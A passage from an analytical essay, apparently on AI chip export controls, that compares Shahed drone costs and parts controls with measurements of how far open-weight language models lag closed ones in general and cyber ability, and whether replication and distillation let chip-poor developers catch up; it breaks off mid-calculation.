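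Their evidence mostly concerns larger drones that are meant to return. A Shahed does not have to survive, so an air force can lose four out of five and still count the raid a success. But the contest they describe has continued with Shaheds. CSIS reports that Ukraine's monthly interception rate against Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, and that Russia improved its antennas partly in response. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* found that drones had made it harder for either army to concentrate its forces or achieve surprise. If so, drones may help a defending army on the ground while helping an attacker bombard cities.

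Interception is also becoming cheaper. Ukrainian companies make small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, the defender spends an average of $6,000 for each Shahed it destroys, and the exchange ratio falls from 114 to about 0.17. This calculation leaves out the radar coverage and trained crews that the interceptors need near the Shahed's route. Jamming can be cheaper still because jammers are reusable. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

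American purchases point in the same direction, though less clearly. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a Pentagon release from November, lists about $782 million of equipment that one office had supplied to Central Command that year, including more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels. Even if the counter-drone systems accounted for the entire sum, their average price would be less than $33,000, a little under that of a Shahed. But the release does not separate interceptors from jammers and other equipment. The United States is also still buying more expensive defences, including Coyotes and their radars under contracts worth $729 million (Evertiq's *Raytheon awarded $729 million in counter-drone contracts* (2026)).

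Attackers also face hidden costs. Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, told Newdick that cheap drones are "no longer that cheap" if each target takes 10 or 20 of them. At $35,000 each, LUCAS drones would cost $350,000 to $700,000 per target. The arithmetic is right, although Tseng has an interest in the comparison. His company has a contract to supply LUCAS with software that is supposed to reduce the number needed to one.

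The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about whether these drones are revolutionary, but Horowitz is right that numbers matter. A defender can reverse the exchange ratio with cheap interceptors, but it must first buy thousands of them.

### What controls on drone parts achieved

Western governments tried to stop Iran and Russia from obtaining parts for these drones. The United States and the European Union, for example, imposed sanctions on Mado, the Iranian company that makes the Shahed's engine. CSIS attributes most of the design changes at Izhevsk to Russia's wish to depend less on foreign components, so the prospect of losing supplies probably affected the design.

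Much of the dependence moved to China, where companies supplied engines, navigation antennas, modems and radios, and later the turbojets for the faster models. Some Western technology also kept arriving. The standard communications unit that Gerans carried in 2025 contained a Raspberry Pi, a cheap British-designed computer popular with hobbyists.

The controls did not keep the weapon scarce, and production grew despite them. According to *Iran's Drone Advantage*, Russia was launching 130 drones a week in March 2024 and later more than 1,100. The controls may have raised Russia's costs or delayed some models, and production might have grown faster without them, but nobody can measure this reliably without knowing what Russia would otherwise have built.

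The Shahed case is a poor guide to whether governments can control advanced AI chips. A Geran, Russia's version of the drone, needs a few civilian components that many companies make and that are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips from very few suppliers. The case is better evidence about whether governments can control cheap weapons made in large numbers. If a weapon works with ordinary components, and a large manufacturing country is willing to sell them, export controls will probably only make it somewhat more expensive.

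### The American bottleneck

The copying of the Shahed is good evidence that the United States has lost its monopoly on inventing useful weapons. It is also evidence that a technological leader can quickly catch up on a weapon it has neglected, at least when the weapon is simple. Neither point implies that advanced technology has stopped mattering, since the Americans used LUCAS, their copy of the Shahed, alongside Tomahawks. We also cannot infer from this case how fast anyone can copy a frontier AI model.

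The United States could not copy Russia's way of producing and revising the drone as easily as the drone itself. CSIS identifies several obstacles. The Pentagon usually gives a weapon to one main contractor, while Russia had two factories competing on the same design. American rules treat commercial parts as a risk that officials must manage, and require a formal proposal before a manufacturer changes a weapon already in service. Most of these rules have defensible reasons, such as safety, but together they prevent manufacturers from revising a drone every few weeks.

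This only partly fits Horowitz's theory, in which one-way drones count as a cheap innovation that requires little reorganisation. Launching them does require little, but building thousands and constantly altering them requires much more, mainly in the offices that buy weapons.

Colonel Nicholas Law, who oversaw experiments with LUCAS, told Schauer that the Pentagon intended several manufacturers to build the drone. The plan followed the example of the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that many American shipyards built during the Second World War. Horowitz and Kahn urged the same approach in March 2026, and thought that with the right investment the United States could match Russia's target of 1,000 drones a day within months. Later that month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to mass-produce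 the drone.

By early November, Central Command had received 1,300 attack drones, including LUCAS and other types, or about four a day over the year to that point. That figure covers only one command, not all American production, but it is far below Russia's target. The Pentagon is buying many more short-range drones. It committed $1.1 billion to drones over 18 months, with 30,000 small attack drones among the first deliveries, according to The Cipher Brief.

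Other companies have started to enter the market. In August, AEVEX won a $41 million contract for one-way attack drones (Singsit 2026, *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones*). On 9 November, Altman (2026) reported in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* that Machina, a Californian robotics company, had won $9 million to prove that its robots could build LUCAS at remote sites. This could eventually ease the shortage of factories and shorten supply lines, but Machina still has to develop a metal airframe and get it qualified (Singsit 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*).

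The Army's plans may also require a different drone. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes a vision of soldiers launching long-range attack drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. A range of 400 to 500 miles covers much of the Persian Gulf region but is short for the Pacific, and Horowitz and Kahn recommend concentrating on the longest-range versions. Longer range requires more fuel and probably a larger airframe, and that kind of change forced Russia to rebuild its production lines.

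## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Premise 4 of the chip strategy, that the leader's margin lasts, is easier to test for language models than for weapons. Researchers can give old and new models the same tasks and compare their scores and release dates. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models were between two and ten months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers test and how they calculate the gap.

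### Counting back from an open model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a Progress Index that puts models of different ages on a common scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses it to measure lag. He takes the best open model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

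lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached the best open score

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was then 64 days. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag was still counted from 1 September and had grown to 93 days.

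The lag therefore rises by one day every day and drops only when someone publishes a better open model. New closed models and weaker open models do not affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368, which left Kimi 31 points behind but did not add to the lag in days. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 175 days earlier. Ergo became the best American open model, but Kimi still determined the overall lag.

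This makes the lag on release day the most favorable figure for open models. Suppose a developer released a model every 90 days, each 64 days behind the frontier at release. The lag would grow from 64 days at each release to 154 days just before the next, and would average 109 days.

The climb has been uneven. By the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers had gone more than two months without a new flagship after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished, according to the columnist 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

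A gap in points, by contrast, can widen overnight with a single closed release. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported in October that Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the two figures may not be comparable.

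The lag also depends on the index. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so the first closed model to reach Kimi's level was Opus 5.5, which also came out in September. That would make the lag on 4 November between 35 and 64 days.

Policymakers would probably rather know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that yet, because no open model has scored 368. Researchers can only measure gaps that have already closed, so the published figures all describe past gaps.

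### Public tests and private ones

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, its own composite of many benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months for the year so far. The two results are weak evidence that the lag grew, because the second figure falls well within the first interval and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

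Both estimates count an open model as having caught up if it could plausibly match the closed model, even when its score is slightly lower. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so Kimi may have been just as good. For the May estimate, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

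The measured lag also depends on when the count starts. Suppose a closed model sets a record on 1 January, another closed model beats it on 1 April, and an open model matches the January record on 1 June. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached that level, which gives a lag of five months. Epoch AI's May method counts from the last day that level was the frontier, which gives two months. Neither method is wrong, but their results are not directly comparable.

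Estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured, even for a single model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, while Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

A more serious problem is that developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can build training exercises that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks. Training on these exercises raises the model's score more than its general ability. A private benchmark is harder to tune to because the developer has not seen the questions.

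A comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that the gap depends heavily on whether the benchmark is public or private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. By mid-2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

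Tuning may not explain the whole difference. To keep their questions secret, researchers often run open models through third-party hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests had also partly leaked to developers of closed models, which would exaggerate the gap.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026, on servers it set up itself. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

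CAISI chose its nine benchmarks, two of them private, before it saw the results. On a public software-engineering benchmark, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6.

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams. It treats each model as a student with some ability and each task as a question with some difficulty:

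probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models even if they have not all attempted the same tasks. It then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, 460 points more than V4 Pro's 800, so it had about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

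The developer's claims and the government's test results also differed for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and clearly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The same tests show why easy benchmarks are poor measures of lag. Once every good model gets nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them, and an open model seems to have caught up. On high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95, a difference within the margin of error. But on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.

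### Lag in cyberattacks

Cyberattack skills are one of the main reasons governments worry about open-weight models. The most detailed measurements are in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which evaluates GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rates 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models from four months before it. V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months before it.

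The second is a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the 4 to 7 months in AISI's summary.

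Long attacks are harder partly because errors accumulate. A model that completes each step 93 percent of the time and cannot retry finishes all 32 steps about one time in ten. At 98.7 percent per step, it finishes about two times in three. Real models can retry, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how two models with similar scores on short tasks can perform very differently on a long one. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

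The open models were cheaper, by widely varying amounts. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But the open models' attempts did not get as far, so a fairer comparison pairs each open model with an Opus model and uses only narrow tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28. These prices include any profit each company makes, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the actual computing costs may differ.

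The next leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested jointly in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times.

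The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability at its release, but that figure would be a misleading measure of how far behind it was at attacking Chrome.

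In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The tests were different from AISI's, so the higher figure does not show that open models had fallen further behind.

Using these lags to forecast is riskier. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had measured. Adding 4 to 7 months to that date would predict open models of the same strength between August and November 2026. Jack Clark's estimate of 12 to 18 months implies April to October 2027. Open models may take longer than usual to match such a large advance, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they will repeat the April jump.

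A model can also be dangerous while it lags behind the frontier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before users receive the update, and an attacker can work back from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The better closed models that existed at the time would not have protected users who were still waiting for the update.

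### The measurements side by side

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, late 2026 | Broad index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Broad index, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public and private tests separately | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private |
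| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall and cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Scharre's estimate of a roughly three-month American lead is at the short end of the range in this table. It matches the broad indexes, which rely heavily on public tests. For unfamiliar or long tasks, six to ten months seems more realistic.

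None of these figures includes closed models that their developers have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before it released the model. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. Open developers hold their models back too, so the lag between finished models is:

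lag at release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

If Anthropic held Claude Fable 5.1 for 114 days before release and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, Kimi's lag would grow from 64 days to 148, or nearly five months, when measured between the finished models. Both delays are guesses, but closed developers probably hold their models longer because they do more safety testing. A government with early access to unreleased American models would then have a longer lead than release dates suggest.

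### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the second era, which began when OpenAI's o1-preview introduced step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. In the third era, that of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

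Three eras provide only two comparisons, and the result depends on which closed model we measure from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If we measure from GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the last two eras, not by half. The result also depends on the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, the closed frontier model of 130 days earlier. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek didn't match o1-preview until it revised R1 four months later.

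Another reason for caution is that they still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. This was partly because Anthropic had built better tools around Fable.

AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, though only in cyber skills. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap at 4 to 8 months, and judged that it had narrowed over two years. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests.

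Open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, partly because of distillation and better algorithms. There is no clear evidence that the lag is shrinking towards zero, and even less that it is growing into the lasting frontier lead that premise 4 requires. Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, nearly three years of chip controls.

### From data centres to home computers

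The best open models are free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Even if a user compressed each weight to half a byte, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, and loading it would require 59 high-end gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Raschka's 64 days is therefore the lag for companies, governments and well-funded groups that own or can rent a server full of AI chips.

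The lag is longer for models that can run on a single gaming card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less, and its data from May 2026 suggest that this was still roughly true. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion weights, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1 (142.8, December 2024) and its successor o3 (147.3, April 2025). It thus reached a level that the frontier had passed 10 to 14 months earlier.

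That comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing a model to fit on a home computer usually makes it somewhat worse. Small models also tend to know fewer facts than large ones, a difference that a composite score can obscure. But even a lag of 18 months is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory. Once a capability runs on an ordinary gaming computer, controls on data-centre chips can no longer prevent people from using it.

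### Who decides what becomes open

Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, and many keep their best models closed. Alibaba has published dozens of Qwen models but sold its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, and did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Meta, which had published the Llama models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

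One such decision can change the lag by months. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open model that spring, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The first closed model to reach Muse Spark's level had come out 62 days earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the open-weight lag by Raschka's method would have fallen to about two months that day, without any change in what developers could build.

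Developers also choose when to publish weights and which capabilities to weaken first. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October but published the weights 12 days later, so 12 of the 64 days of lag were Moonshot's choice. It also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026)). Future measurements of the cyber lag will therefore reflect open developers' caution as well as their skill.

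Chip controls might target terrorist groups or the Chinese government, and the open-weight lag applies to them differently. A terrorist group can use only models that developers publish or that it can steal, so the lag is a fair measure of how long it must wait for frontier capabilities. The Chinese government could presumably also use Alibaba's closed models, so the lag may overstate how far behind China is. If Chinese companies had published no weights, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open model on 3 December 2026, and the open-weight lag would have been 177 days instead of 93, even though China's own lag would have been the same.

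## Can rivals copy their way past a shortage of chips?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), combined. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI examines three ways a developer with few chips could stay this close. It could invent better methods faster than its rivals, replicate methods they have published or leaked, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention could put it ahead of the leader. The other two mainly help it catch up, though doing so leaves it better placed to overtake later.

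A method that works does not necessarily narrow the gap. It has to help the poorer side more. If efficiency means the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute, then

new gap = old gap × (leader's gain in efficiency ÷ follower's gain in efficiency)

Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower. If a new algorithm makes both sides three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower becomes more efficient, by a factor of four, the gap falls to 2.5-fold. If the leader's efficiency triples while the follower's doubles, the gap grows to 15-fold, even though the follower's models have improved.

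### Old capabilities for followers, new ones for leaders

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of such falls in cost. The "access effect" is that more people can afford any given capability. The "performance effect" is that any given budget buys more capability, so the leader, with the largest budget, reaches new capabilities while followers gain the ones it already had.

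If the cost of any given capability falls to a third each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $333 million in a year and $111 million in two. A follower with $100 million to spend on training can therefore afford it after about 25 months. By then, a leader with $1 billion to spend can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten.

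The same reasoning gives the follower's lag in years, as long as both budgets stay constant and both sides get each improvement at the same time:

lag = log(gap in compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

The yearly gain is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three well-known estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. In another essay, Epoch AI puts its best guess at tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because researchers often don't know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend.

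| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a 2.5-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 5 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 3 months |

The measured lags, of two to ten months, mostly fit the right-hand column, as we would expect if copying had saved Chinese developers roughly three quarters of the compute they would otherwise have needed. But very fast software progress could also produce a short lag without any copying. So could growing budgets, because a follower that buys more chips each year reaches the leader's earlier level sooner. If both sides' compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the pace of worldwide AI chip sales, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply a lag of 14 months with a tenfold compute gap and about five and a half months with a 2.5-fold gap. We therefore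 can't infer from the lag alone how much copying has helped Chinese developers.

The same gap in compute also matters more for some tasks than for others. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. In direct contests, such as automated trading, even a slightly better model can take most of the gains. A follower that has cut the gap to 2.5 may translate documents well enough and still lose to the leader's model in a direct contest.

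### Does better software favour whoever has more chips?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that improvements do not all help everyone equally, although the calculation above assumed they do. They compared two designs for language models. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back directly at every earlier piece, and nearly all current language models descend from it. The team trained small models of each kind at a range of sizes and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same error.

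At an easy level of error, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At a harder one, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. Extending the curves to the training budgets typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a saving of 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text accounts for another 3.7 times, and that saving also depends on scale. All the other improvements they counted come to only 2.6 times. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,400. Because the savings multiply, the natural way to share out the credit is by logarithms:

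log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(352 × 3.7 × 2.6) ≈ 0.88

Two changes that help mainly at large scale accounted for 88 percent of the progress. For a developer with a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be only about twentyfold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

The disadvantage this implies for anyone short of chips is easy to overstate. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Chinese laboratories are also not tiny. If the saving grows smoothly from twentyfold at 10¹⁶ operations to about 3,400-fold at 10²², each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.3. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would then get a little under half of the leader's saving, which would handicap it but hardly shut it out.

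There is also some doubt about why large-scale methods have dominated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the leader has a T of 10 and the follower a T of 1. If A rises from 1 to 10, the leader's capability goes from 10 to 100, while the follower's stays at 1 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. But the paper adds that developers may have found algorithms that need so much compute because they were scaling up and looking for methods that suited large runs. If so, researchers who cannot scale up might find methods that work better at their own scale. Nobody has tested this deliberately, although American chip controls come close to such a test.

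Better data may be easier for followers to obtain. In an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on every combination of seven public model designs and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Anyone can download those text collections. However, the runs were small, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, and careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which can absorb more mediocre text. The experiment also left out the expert-written problems and practice environments that frontier developers pay for and keep private.

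### Inventing more with less

A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to take risks on unusual methods that save compute. A company about to spend a billion dollars on one training run would rather use methods it trusts. DeepSeek is the best example of how a shortage can help, since it has produced several original methods that other developers now use.

Epoch AI still doubts that poorer laboratories invent faster overall. Most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments rather than the final training run, so a shortage of chips is also a shortage of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods which help only at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small trials, so a laboratory that can run only small trials may discard them. The record is consistent with this, since scaling laws, large Transformer models and reasoning models, which work through a problem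 step by step before answering, all came from Google or OpenAI.

Money also helps frontier companies attract researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, though living costs in China are lower. Frontier companies can also increasingly run AI systems as researchers, which gives them another way to use chips to develop new ideas. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the resulting speed-up in research was noticeable but not yet decisive. If it grows, the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in chips stays the same.

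### Repeating what a rival has done

Replication takes fewer resources than invention because the imitator already knows it can be done. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method, but at first it published only an outline of how the program worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train.

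Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is ten times that. If the guess is about right, DeepSeek made up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute here, at least on some benchmarks. But reasoning was an unusually large advance that nobody had yet refined, so the second developer still had a lot of easy progress to make.

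Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during those months. Copying has not removed the need for research compute either, since MiniMax and Zhipu both still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Richer laboratories also replicate their rivals' work, and they may do it faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the o1 method within about two weeks of its announcement. This is weak evidence, but plausible for a company with plenty of chips to spare for experiments. Leading laboratories also publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in detail in 2019, but included almost none of this in its 2023 paper on GPT-4. Chinese developers still publish a good deal, so replication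 now probably helps the richer side at least as much as the poorer one.

### What a model can learn from a stronger one

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes Epoch AI's test most clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from except those it built itself.

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which had R1 produce about 800,000 worked examples and used them to train smaller models that Alibaba had already published as Qwen2.5. The table gives the models' scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, an easier set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 stores far more weights than the table suggests, but uses only 37 billion for each token.

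| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. Its GPQA score overstates its ability, because guessing among the four possible answers earns 25 percent. It scored 9 points above that baseline, compared with its teacher's 46. An easy benchmark can therefore make a distilled model look like a nearly perfect copy when a harder one shows that most of the ability is missing.

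DeepSeek also trained a small model, the 32-billion-weight Qwen, through extensive trial and error on problems with checkable answers instead of showing it R1's examples. That version scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 73 percent for the version distilled from R1.

The teaching was also remarkably cheap. Epoch AI puts the 800,000 examples at about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass through them with the 32-billion-weight model takes

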